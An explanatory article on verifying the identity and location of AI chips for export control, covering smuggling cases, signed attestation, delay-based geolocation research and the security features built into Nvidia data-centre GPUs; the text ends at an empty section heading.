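# Device identity and location verification built into AI chips

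## The two questions: which chip is this, and where is it?

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, usually a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). Device identity and location verification are techniques for checking remotely which chip is responding and where it is. For device identity, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip, which the chip uses to sign messages that no other chip could have signed. For location verification, a server at a known place measures how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that the chip cannot be far away. Both techniques predate the current interest in them, which comes from US export controls on AI chips since 2022 and the smuggling that followed.

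### Export controls and diversion

Developers of the most capable AI models need very large numbers of accelerators. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the example of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They explain that governments look to the hardware because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, while anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them round the world. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC dominates fabrication, and ASML is one of the few suppliers of chipmaking machinery. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them can leave the trade in ordinary electronics nearly untouched.

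The United States imposed its first sweeping limits on sales to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a reposted news report. O'Gara and colleagues describe the aim as limiting military and surveillance uses by adversaries. The latest rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's stated purpose, which is to stop certain foreign actors from "leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" to threaten American security and foreign policy.

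The United States bans the sale to China of Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell-family chips but decides case by case on the H20 and the more powerful H200 (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that H200 sales temporarily help Chinese firms make up a shortage of computing power for training frontier models. That shortage presumably also sustains demand for smuggled chips.

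Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow. It is possible on a large scale because a chip's designer often does not sell to the final user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), describes a chip passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, with an opening for smugglers at each sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual pattern: a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

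Recent criminal cases fit this description. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reported that US authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026, accusing him of sending GPU servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. US prosecutors had charged three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro in March. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 to China, and Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* adds that the route involved a server trader with approved-buyer status. Vetting buyers does not help much if nobody checks again after the sale.

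The November 2026 rule targets transit countries by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties. It sets separate terms for the United Arab Emirates. It also increases scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad, the feature that *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts first. But a licence records only where the buyer has promised to put the chips. BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas inspections to find out where they went. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the bureau has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the initial export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

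The number of chips diverted is uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor" and puts the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one percent. That figure covers only what investigators have detected, while the larger estimates come from statistical models that rely on assumptions about undetected smuggling. Feldgoise concedes that the total depends heavily on whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

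### Identity, configuration and location

Serial numbers printed inside a server prove little, because a smuggler can replace the labels. A number that software reports is no better on its own, because it isn't secret and anyone who has seen it can repeat it. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s, whose sale to China the United States restricts, through monitoring pages on Chinese network addresses. The pages showed exact model names and unique device identifiers without requiring a password, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Anyone who copied those identifiers could present them as coming from a machine in Singapore.

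A better check has to separate three things that a chip's owner might need to prove. The first is identity, meaning that this is the same chip the vendor made and sold under a particular licence. The second is configuration, meaning the firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) and settings now in force. The third is location, meaning where the chip physically is. Proving one does not prove the others. A genuine chip may run altered firmware that misreports its activity, or it may run unaltered firmware in the wrong country.

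None of the three establishes who is using the chip. Chinese companies can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre whose chips are all where the licence requires them to be. The November 2026 rule addresses this with a separate licence requirement for data centres that supply large amounts of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and other listed countries. Location checks could not detect a breach of that requirement.

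### Signatures, nonces and attestation

Public-key cryptography solves the problem of copied serial numbers by giving a device a secret it can use without revealing. The device holds a private key, which is a very large number, and anyone may know the matching public key. The device computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. No practical computation today can derive the private key from the public key, so collecting old signatures doesn't help an eavesdropper produce a new one.

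Old signatures could still cause trouble if the party doing the checking, the verifier, accepted them. A smuggler might record a chip's replies in Singapore and play them back after moving it. The verifier prevents this with a nonce, a fresh random number in each challenge:

1. The verifier picks the nonce and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the nonce, together with whatever else it has to report, and returns the result.
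3. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key and confirms that the nonce is the one it has just sent.

Nobody could have known the number in advance, so the chip must have signed it after the verifier sent the challenge. The exchange also helps with location checks, because the verifier can measure the time between sending the challenge and receiving the signature.

The verifier also needs to know that the public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program on somebody's laptop. The vendor therefore signs a certificate, a statement that links the key to the device. A certificate chain connects the chip's own certificate to a key that the vendor is known to hold. Nvidia gives each of its data-centre GPUs a certificate during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*.

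Attestation extends the signed reply to cover configuration, so that a device proves both its identity and its state to a remote party. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* stresses that the device can do this without revealing more than necessary. The signed report typically contains "measurements", which are cryptographic hashes of the firmware and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the original changes. The verifier compares these hashes with the values for approved versions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

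A valid signature shows that someone used the private key. It shows that a particular chip used it only if the key has never left that chip. Even then, the signature doesn't show that the signed statement is true. If a chip takes its position from a forged satellite signal and signs it, the verifier receives a false position with a valid signature.

### Three classes of adversary

How much protection a check needs depends on who wants to defeat it. CNAS distinguishes three contexts, and IAPS adds examples and the level of security needed for each context. "Adversary" here means anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, which may be a company that only wants to avoid a regulation.

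In the minimally adversarial case, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. IAPS's example is a US technology company under domestic regulation, for which basic security measures are enough. Covertly adversarial attackers, such as an international shell company, will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. Hardware or software has to be exceptionally secure against them. Openly adversarial attackers, such as a rogue state or its intelligence agency, spend very heavily and don't care whether they are discovered, so IAPS calls for provably secure hardware or software.

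The middle class matters most for smuggling, but its boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. A shell company that plans to vanish needs to escape notice only until the chips have left. The data centre that receives them in China may care about discovery mainly because the supplier could then lose its next shipment. A smuggler's customer also has the hardware in hand, and CNAS warns that vendors did not typically design the commercial versions of these security features to resist a well-resourced attacker in that position.

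### Ways of locating a device

IAPS compares three types of method. The figures below are its own. The precision figures for network and radio methods come from mobile-phone tracking in cities, and an internet address alone may locate a device much less precisely.

| Method | How it works | Typical precision | Ease of falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | The device calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it | About 3–100 m | Easy: one demonstration attack cost about $200 |
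| Network address or radio beacons | The verifier matches an internet address, or the phone masts and wifi routers in range, to a known place | About 50–500 m | Easy: one demonstration attack cost less than $120 |
| Signal delay | Trusted servers at known places time the device's replies | About 10–1,000 km | Harder: the attacker must make a distant chip reply as fast as a near one |

Satellite positioning is by far the most precise option, but civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a transmitter that imitates them can make a receiver report any location the transmitter's operator chooses. Researchers from the University of Texas at Austin once steered an $80 million yacht off course this way without the ship's instruments detecting a problem. Receivers that resist such forgery typically need extra hardware, such as several antennas, and an accelerator has little room for it. GPS signals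 also don't reliably get through the walls and metal of a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* likewise called GPS impractical there.

Network addresses work indoors, and Lava used them to place the 32 B300s in China. The firm cautioned that the result "is not definitive", since a proxy or a virtual private network could route the traffic through China while the hardware sat elsewhere. A smuggler can use the same method to make a chip in China appear to be in another country.

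Delay became the favoured method for chips in data centres because it avoids both difficulties. It uses the servers' existing network connection and probably requires no new hardware on the chip. More important, the easiest way to cheat is to slow a reply down, which only makes the chip look farther from the server it is supposed to be near. To make the chip look closer, the reply would have to arrive sooner, and it cannot travel faster than light. IAPS does not claim that the method is secure against everyone, because more capable adversaries could use a private fibre line, which avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, to send replies faster than a verifier expects.

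The trade-off is that the location estimate is coarse. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 300 km apart, so a method with an error of several hundred kilometres may fail to tell them apart, though it could still show that a chip in either city is not in Shanghai. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, puts the precision at about 50 miles, near the better end of IAPS's range.

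CSET reached a similar preference by a different method. Feldgoise and his colleagues compared geolocation with physical, mail-in and video inspections and with inventory software. They judged only physical inspection and timed replies to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspection never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. Feldgoise still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and says timing has serious limitations of its own.

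### Three design rules

Besides the engineering, there is a debate about how such checks should behave, and three rules recur in it. They have no official standing as a set, and different people argued for them separately and for different reasons.

First, the chip's owner should know about the check. CNAS holds that governing chips through their hardware requires neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and IAPS describes location verification as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify. US authorities have, however, secretly placed tracking devices in some chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Disclosure also does not remove every objection. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns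 that governments or others could use hardware monitoring against people who use their chips legitimately, and telling owners about the surveillance would not end it.

The second rule is that a failed check should lead to questions and leave the chip running. The Chip Security Act, a bill on detecting diversion, includes a clause saying it does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Congress was still negotiating the bill within the annual defence bill in November 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Nvidia opposes kill switches. By contrast, CNAS proposed operating licences in 2024, renewable permissions without which a chip would stop working. IAPS lists disabling or slowing a chip among the possible responses to a suspicious location, along with investigating it.

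The third rule is that vendors should use common formats, so that a verifier can read reports from different makers' chips in the same way. CNAS asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write technical standards and reference implementations for wide adoption, in order to get the mechanisms into chips sooner. Industry bodies, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, have also called for work on standardisation, but as a review to complete before Congress legislates. Their letter called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and urged Congress to reconsider them.

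## 1993 to 2024: measuring distance by signal delay

In the early 1990s, cryptographers studied the timing of replies for use in identity checks at doors. About ten years later, network researchers used it to locate internet servers. Both groups relied on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, so the delay before a reply limits how far away the responder can be.

### The distance bound

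Suppose that a landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends a challenge to a chip and starts a clock. The signal has to reach the chip, the chip has to compute its reply, and the reply has to travel back. The time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply is the round-trip time (RTT). It cannot be shorter than twice the distance divided by the signal's speed, plus the processing time. Rearranging this gives the distance bound, the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

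distance ≤ ½ × (RTT − processing time) × signal speed

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Because the signal travels out and back, each millisecond of round-trip time, excluding processing, adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. If a reply takes 7 ms and the chip spent 2 ms of that on signing, the chip is at most 500 km away.

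If the verifier subtracts too much processing time, it will underestimate how far away the chip could be. If the chip in this example can actually sign in 1 ms, the signal had 6 ms to travel and the chip could be 600 km away. It is safest to subtract only the shortest time in which any chip of that model could produce the signature. Subtracting nothing is always safe, but it makes the distance limit 100 km looser for every millisecond the chip spends signing.

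Choosing which signal speed to assume involves a similar trade-off. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a bound based on that speed holds even if the chip's owner has a satellite or radio link. But it also makes every calculated distance 50% larger. IAPS estimates, from some trials with real network delays, that chips close to a landmark would then fail to prove their location perhaps more than half the time. The lower speed, for light in cable, also depends on the type of cable. Light travels at nearly its vacuum speed in hollow-core fibre, although Cho, Weinberg and colleagues noted in *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (2024) that such fibre was not yet usable over long distances.

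Signal delay gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, because the line may be congested or the owner may have delayed the answer. A verifier can therefore disprove a false location claim only by showing that the chip is near somewhere else. If a landmark in Seoul gets a reply within 2 ms, the chip is within 200 km of Seoul and cannot be in Singapore. A dishonest owner can avoid giving that evidence by answering slowly. For export controls, it therefore makes more sense to ask for proof that the chip is near its licensed location, and to treat a slow reply as a failure to provide that proof.

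### Distance bounding

The cryptographers had much shorter distances in mind. In *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, Brands and Chaum (1994) give the example of a person identifying himself cryptographically at the entrance to a building. The access system must check that the person's device is at the entrance. Otherwise an impostor could stand there and relay messages between the system and the real device somewhere else, and every signature would still be valid.

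At the speed of light, one metre adds less than 7 nanoseconds to the round trip. A signature takes far longer than that to compute, and an uncertainty of a single microsecond in the signing time would leave 150 metres of doubt. Brands and Chaum, who presented their work at a conference in 1993, therefore separated the step that needs a clock from the step that needs a signature:

1. The device picks a string of random bits and commits to them, which means that it sends a value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
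2. The verifier sends one random bit and starts the clock. The device compares it with the next of its own bits and immediately returns a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. They repeat this for every bit in the string.
3. With the timing finished, the device reveals its bits and signs the whole record of challenges and answers. The verifier checks the signature, the answers and the times.

Each answer depends on an unpredictable challenge, so the device can answer early only by guessing. A guess has a one in two chance of being right in each round, so the chance of guessing right in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million. The commitment prevents the device from choosing its bits afterwards to fit answers it sent early. The signature can take any length of time, because the timed rounds are already over.

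Over the internet this separation matters less, because the distances run to hundreds of kilometres and a verifier can subtract a steady processing time. Kohls and Diaz (2021), in *VerLoc*, suggest that a server could answer each challenge with a hash of the challenge and a shared secret, and that the hashing time would count towards the RTT. The verifier can allow for this time without losing accuracy if it is about the same on every machine, but large variation adds error.

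The separation also creates a problem when the device's owner is the suspect. The person at the door normally wants to protect his own credentials, but a smuggler might give the secret bits to an accomplice near the landmark, who could answer quickly while the distant chip supplied the signature later. The secret used for the quick answers therefore has to stay inside the chip, like the signing key.

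### Constraint-based geolocation

A single distance bound gives a circle around one landmark, so finding a position requires bounds from several landmarks. Gueye and colleagues published a method for this, called constraint-based geolocation, in 2004. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes and builds on this method.

Each landmark first times replies from all the others, whose positions are known, and so collects pairs of delays and distances. Real routes are slower than a straight fibre, so the method uses these pairs to estimate how far a signal actually gets in a given time. For each landmark, it fits a straight line to the pairs with the least delay for their distance, and this line gives the greatest distance that any delay is likely to represent. The landmarks then time replies from the target. The verifier turns each delay into a radius, draws a circle around each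 landmark and looks for the area where all the circles overlap.

Landmarks normally repeat each measurement and keep the shortest time, because congestion can only add delay. Sheng and colleagues used 20 packets for each measurement, and Kohls and Diaz used 200.

As a simplified example, take three landmarks, A, B and C, at the corners of a triangle with sides of 600 km. The fastest round trip between any two of them takes 8 ms, so each millisecond of round-trip time represents 75 km here, against 100 km for a straight fibre. The landmarks then time replies from a chip, and the verifier subtracts the processing time:

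| Landmark | RTT minus processing time | Radius at fibre speed | Radius after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 ms | 400 km | 300 km |
| B | 6 ms | 600 km | 450 km |
| C | 6 ms | 600 km | 450 km |

At fibre speed, the three circles overlap in an area about 520 km across at its widest point, which calibration reduces to about 170 km. Narrowing the location this much requires all three circles. For example, a site 250 km from A, directly away from B and C, lies inside A's circle but is more than 800 km from B, so the chip cannot be there.

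If the owner delays every reply by 4 ms, each calibrated radius grows by 300 km. The overlap becomes much larger but still contains the chip's true position.

The circles at fibre speed follow from physics, provided that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. The more precise calibrated circles need an extra assumption, that the chip's connection is no better than the best one found among the landmarks, and a private fibre line could be better. IAPS later proposed a calibration curve with about 95% of the observed points below it, so about one measured pair in twenty is farther apart than the curve allows.

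Without calibration, however, the method often can't confirm a location precisely enough to be useful. Sheng and colleagues tested three ways of converting delay into distance on machines in the United States, using 450 landmarks. Using fibre speed alone, they confirmed that about 67% of the machines were within 1,000 km of their claimed position. Constraint-based geolocation confirmed about 85%. Their own method, which replaces the straight line with a curve that follows the most favourable pairs more closely, confirmed about 95%.

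### Why delay is a poor guide to distance

The example converted delay to distance at the same rate in every direction, but on the real internet the rate varies by route. Average round-trip times from Seoul are about 356 ms to Shanghai and about 349 ms to Bratislava, according to IAPS, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. At 100 km per millisecond, either figure gives a bound of roughly 35,000 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so neither measurement rules out any location. The fastest of many replies might give a tighter bound than these averages.

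Traffic often takes an indirect route because its path depends on the available cables, congestion and agreements between network operators. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It would cover 11,050 km, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. Sheng and colleagues found that even within North America, a round trip of 30 ms could correspond to distances from about 400 to 1,500 km.

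More elaborate statistics do not solve this over long distances. Cho and colleagues review two decades of attempts and conclude that landmarks far from the target are much less useful than nearby ones, however sophisticated the model. Once the one-way travel time exceeds 30 ms, detours and slow connections usually affect it more than distance does, and both are common outside Europe and North America. A few landmarks near the target are enough to estimate its location to within tens of kilometres.

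Routes also change over time. Cho and colleagues compared the fastest round trips between landmarks in different hours of one day and found them almost perfectly correlated. Earlier work suggested that typical delays on long routes stay stable for only hours or a few days, so landmarks have to keep recalibrating. The top speed that Cho and colleagues measured between landmarks was 153 km per millisecond, against an estimate of 133 in 2006, and they presume that the difference reflects improvements in the global network. If a calibration isn't updated as the network gets faster, the circles based on it will gradually become too small.

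### How accurate the methods are

Kohls and Diaz designed VerLoc for networks where nobody can be sure which servers to trust. The servers time each other's replies, and the software searches for the position that best fits all the delays. In a simulation of 1,000 servers in 15 European countries, with at least 80 reference servers for each target, the median error was 103 km. The software identified the right country 92% of the time.

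Kohls and Diaz then tested a simplified version on Nym, an anonymity network whose operators had installed the software. For 943 servers in Europe, the median error was 60 km and the average was 178 km, so a minority of the estimates were badly wrong. Some of the error may come from the reference positions, because operators had entered the name of their town and the researchers used the coordinates of its centre. Using 40 reference servers instead of 80 changed the median error by less than half a kilometre.

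The location of the reference servers also affects whether checks succeed. In the simulation, 95% of the failed checks for servers in Spain involved reference servers that all lay in one direction, which can easily happen for a country at the corner of the continent. In Romania, which is more central, the share was 20%. A coastal data centre with reference servers only on its landward side could have the same problem.

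Sheng and colleagues, who were then all at the blockchain company Witness Chain, measured something different from Kohls and Diaz. An error says how far an estimate turned out to be from the truth. Their "uncertainty" is the greatest distance at which a machine could be from the place it claims, given all the delays. For export controls the second figure is more relevant, because an estimate can be close to the truth while the measurements still leave another country possible. They ran the test on 450 machines in the United States with three sets of landmarks:

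| Landmarks | Uncertainty below 100 km | Uncertainty below 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% of machines | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

IAPS describes this as similar in precision to the European result of about 100 km. That comparison is generous, because fewer than half the machines were located to within 100 km, even with 450 landmarks.

The researchers also had 206 machines in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba claim to be in the United States. The uncertainty exceeded 1,000 km in every case, so a limit of 1,000 km caught all the false claims. But the same limit rejected 5% of the machines that gave their true locations with 450 landmarks, 15% with 37 and 20% with 22. Raising it to 1,500 km cut the false alarms with 450 landmarks to 2% but let through about a tenth of the false claims.

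In a smaller test, eight machines in Europe and South America sent their traffic through virtual private networks (VPNs) in the United States to appear to be there. The longer route made their positions look less certain. The uncertainty was at least about 5,000 km without a VPN and rose to more than 9,000 km in the worst case with one.

Sheng and colleagues designed their system around signed replies, but the machines that stood in for the targets could not run the program, so the landmarks timed ordinary unsigned replies instead. The accuracy figures therefore leave out any error from signing. That error could be larger on an AI chip if its signing time varies.

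Using hundreds of landmarks for every check is slow, and sending so many requests at once can resemble an attack. Cho and colleagues studied how few landmarks are enough. They used 780 landmarks around the world to test 559 servers run by commercial virtual private networks, whose operators often exaggerate the number of countries they cover. For each server, they checked whether any reply had come back too quickly for the server to be in the claimed country.

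Using 14 randomly chosen landmarks produced the same verdict as the full set for 90% of the servers, but matching it for 97.5% required 180. The best selection method started with 100 random landmarks, then added others that were on different networks and far from those already chosen. With 280 landmarks, or 36% of the total, it matched the full set's verdict for every server.

That result is about efficiency and does not show that the verdicts were correct. Cho and colleagues had no independent record of where the servers were, so they measured agreement with their own full set of landmarks. Their test also accepts a claim unless a reply contradicts it. A smuggler who delayed every reply would pass, so the test is better suited to catching exaggerated advertising than deliberate evasion of export controls.

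Newer work also uses RIPE Atlas, the worldwide network of internet-measuring devices from which Cho and colleagues took their landmarks. *GeoFINDR* (2025) uses about 850 of the network's better-equipped machines to check whether cloud servers are where the provider says they are. It recommends that real deployments set up their own landmarks for more control. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026) uses past measurements from the network, which now has more than 14,000 devices, to check whether the locations given by commercial databases are physically possible. It limits its claims to the addresses and places those devices cover.

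The uneven coverage of landmarks matters for chip smuggling. In the December 2022 study by Cho and colleagues, Europe had 438 of the 780 landmarks and Asia had 122, spread over 31 countries. The accuracy figures from Kohls and Diaz come from Europe, and those from Sheng and colleagues come from the United States. Neither set shows how well the method would distinguish Malaysia from its neighbours, or one Gulf state from another. Fewer landmarks and longer detours would probably both make the results worse there.

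### Added delay and compromised landmarks

In 2010, Gill and colleagues studied what a target can achieve by delaying its replies. According to IAPS, they could move the estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection, and a better chance over shorter distances. The true position still lies in the overlap of the circles, as in the example above. But many methods report a single best estimate, such as the middle of the overlap, and selective delays can shift that estimate far.

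An owner can create doubt about a chip's location without moving the estimate. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so at fibre speed one extra millisecond of delay is enough to make the two cities hard to tell apart. Poor measurements caused by cheating are also hard to distinguish from those caused by a poor network.

IAPS suggests a fixed time limit for the reply. If the reply arrives late, the verifier treats the location as unproven and does not try to estimate it. Adding delay then cannot make a false location look proven. It can still leave a true location unproven, and honest owners with bad connections will sometimes miss the limit.

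A compromised landmark is more dangerous than a dishonest target because it can report that a reply arrived sooner than it did. The target cannot fake an early reply on its own, since it must wait for the nonce before answering. IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which an adversary who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km.

Sheng and colleagues protect against this by discarding the readings that place the tightest limits on the target's position. They discard a share of readings equal to the share of landmarks that might be corrupt. If their assumption about that share is right, the remaining area still contains the target, but it is larger than it would be with only honest landmarks. In their test with 450 landmarks, the system tolerated 2% corrupt landmarks with an error rate of 12%.

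In simulation, VerLoc tolerated many more dishonest servers. With 50 dishonest servers out of 1,000 and no countermeasures, between a third and half of the false location claims succeeded. Kohls and Diaz then added a score that falls when a server's delays are implausibly long or short for its claimed position. With that score, no false claim succeeded until about 30% of the servers were dishonest. However, the system wrongly rejected 23 honest servers when 20% of servers were dishonest and 58 when 25% were. The earlier results come from a different test, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

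Both systems have to cope with landmarks run by strangers. A chip vendor or government could operate its own landmarks, which should reduce the risk, but someone could still break into those servers. IAPS points out that landmarks inside China would make estimates there more precise but would also be easier for Chinese state agents to reach.

### Colluding devices

The methods so far assume that only one device is answering. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky, 2009) asked whether a device could use its position as its only credential, with no secret key. If the claimed position lies inside the triangle formed by three landmarks, a single cheating device anywhere else is farther from at least one landmark than the claimed position is, so its reply to that landmark arrives late. The paper proved that several cheating devices, suitably placed around the claimed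 position, can together give every landmark the right answer at the right time, although none of them is there. This remains true even if the method relies on hard mathematical problems, as most cryptography does.

The proof assumes that the honest device differs from the accomplices only in its position, so its answers depend only on the messages it receives. The accomplices can intercept those messages, share them at full signal speed and work out what the honest device would have said. They have all the messages in time because the direct path between two accomplices is never longer than the path through the claimed position. The theorem also puts no limit on how much information they can collect. The same researchers showed that secure positioning becomes possible if the landmarks can send more information than the accomplices can retain.

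If nobody can copy the chip's private key, accomplices who share every challenge among themselves still cannot produce the answer, because only the chip can sign it. The challenge therefore has to travel to wherever the chip really is, and the signature has to travel back. Another genuine chip at the claimed place would not help, since its signatures match a different public key. The accomplices might still provide a faster route than the verifier had allowed for, which could defeat a calibrated circle, but they cannot beat a bound based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

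If the owner can extract the key and give each accomplice a copy, however, they can all sign, and the impossibility result applies again.

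## How accelerators came to carry fused identities and sign reports about themselves

A timed reply is evidence about one particular chip only if no other device holds that chip's signing key. Nvidia built such a key into its H100 GPU for confidential computing, not export control. Confidential computing lets a customer run programs on a rented server without the server's operator being able to read or alter them. For example, before a hospital sends patient records to a cloud company's GPU for processing, it needs to know that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the firmware. It can't inspect the machine, so it relies on a report that the GPU signs.

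In that arrangement, the GPU's user does the checking because it doesn't fully trust the company running the server. Under export controls, a vendor or a government would do the checking, and the party it distrusts may own the chip. Nvidia designed the features to solve the hospital's problem, which explains much of what the signed report includes and omits.

### How the features arrived

Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an Nvidia white paper, traces the features back to the V100. Nvidia added them one generation at a time:

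| Generation | Announced | What Nvidia added |
|---|---|---|
| Volta (V100) | 2017 | A check that nobody has altered the start-up firmware |
| Turing (T4) | 2018 | Encrypted firmware, which is harder for attackers to search for flaws |
| Ampere (A100) | 2020 | A separate microcontroller that checks whether Nvidia has withdrawn the firmware version |
| Hopper (H100) | 2022 | A root of trust on the GPU itself, and signed reports of what the GPU runs |
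| Blackwell (B200) | 2024 | Encrypted links between GPUs, and support for faster encryption between GPU and processor |

The H100's hardware was ready before its software. Nvidia opened confidential computing on the H100 to early users in July 2023 and released it generally in April 2024, according to its developer page *Confidential Compute*. Nvidia's release notes (2025) list support for a single B200 in August 2025. Nvidia now also advertises the feature on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in *Confidential AI Solutions*.

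Blackwell's additions protect data in transit. When a customer uses all eight GPUs of a Hopper server together, Nvidia leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. Blackwell encrypts that traffic. It can also encrypt data directly as it passes between the GPU and the server's main processor, whereas Hopper has to copy encrypted data through a shared area of memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the direct method needs a compatible processor, and they still described its use as a future option.

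Blackwell changed very little about identity and configuration. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for one GPU as identical to Hopper's, with the same software, steps and result contents. The H100 is therefore a good guide to the newer chips that smugglers now want.

### In the factory

A fuse is a tiny element on the chip that the factory can set only once, so a row of fuses can hold a number permanently, even without power. According to Nertney, Nvidia burns a private key, called the device identity key, into the fuses of each H100, keeps the matching public key, and destroys every other copy of the private key during manufacturing.

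A chip can also generate its own secret key from a source of randomness on the chip and burn it into its own fuses, so no copy ever exists outside the chip. If the factory generates the key and holds it even briefly, everyone who relies on the key has to trust that the vendor destroyed all other copies.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small security processor inside the GPU, called SEC2, can read the key, which is inaccessible to the GPU's other parts and the server's software. Nvidia has published only outlines of the design, so Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct it from patents, open-source driver code and their own experiments on an H100. Some details remain unclear, including which processor produces the signed report. Nvidia's patents describe SEC2 doing this, while a talk at an Nvidia conference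 named a different processor. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are in the part of the GPU that users have to trust anyway.

Nvidia then vouches for the public key with a chain of five certificates. The first is a root certificate, which Nvidia signs with its own key. The next three are for the GPU model, the provisioner (the authority that certifies individual devices) and the individual GPU's identity key. The last is for an attestation key, which the GPU uses to sign reports.

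Each GPU also has an identifying number. Like a serial number, it proves nothing by itself, but a verifier can use it to fetch the GPU's certificate from an Nvidia service.

The chain ties a key to Nvidia but not to a customer, so somebody enforcing an export licence would need a separate record of which key went to which buyer. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes many of the standards in this field. Its *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) draws a similar distinction between statements about a device's origin and supply chain and reports on its current state.

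### At start-up

When the GPU powers on, each program checks the next before letting it run. This chain starts with the root of trust, the part of the chip whose correctness everything else depends on. Nothing checks the root of trust itself, so designers keep it small and make its code unchangeable.

On the H100, the first processor to start is the Foundation Security Processor. Its permanent code checks the signature on its firmware, and on some boards a separate Microchip controller checks the same firmware independently. Gu and colleagues describe what happens next:

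1. The driver, the program through which the server's operating system controls the GPU, loads two more pieces of firmware into the server's memory.
2. The Foundation Security Processor copies the smaller piece into the GPU and checks Nvidia's signature on it.
3. That piece starts running, copies in the larger one and checks its signature.
4. The larger piece takes over the GPU's initialisation and day-to-day management.

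The server's owner can alter the firmware files while they are in ordinary memory, but the signature would then no longer match and the GPU would not run them. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset, according to Nertney.

This process is called secure boot, and it can only accept or reject firmware. If Nvidia signed an old version before anyone found a flaw in it, that version will still start unless the GPU can detect that Nvidia has withdrawn it. Measured boot adds a record by having the GPU store a measurement of each piece of firmware as it loads. A remote verifier can then check what started and reject a version that the GPU accepted.

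### Keys that depend on the firmware

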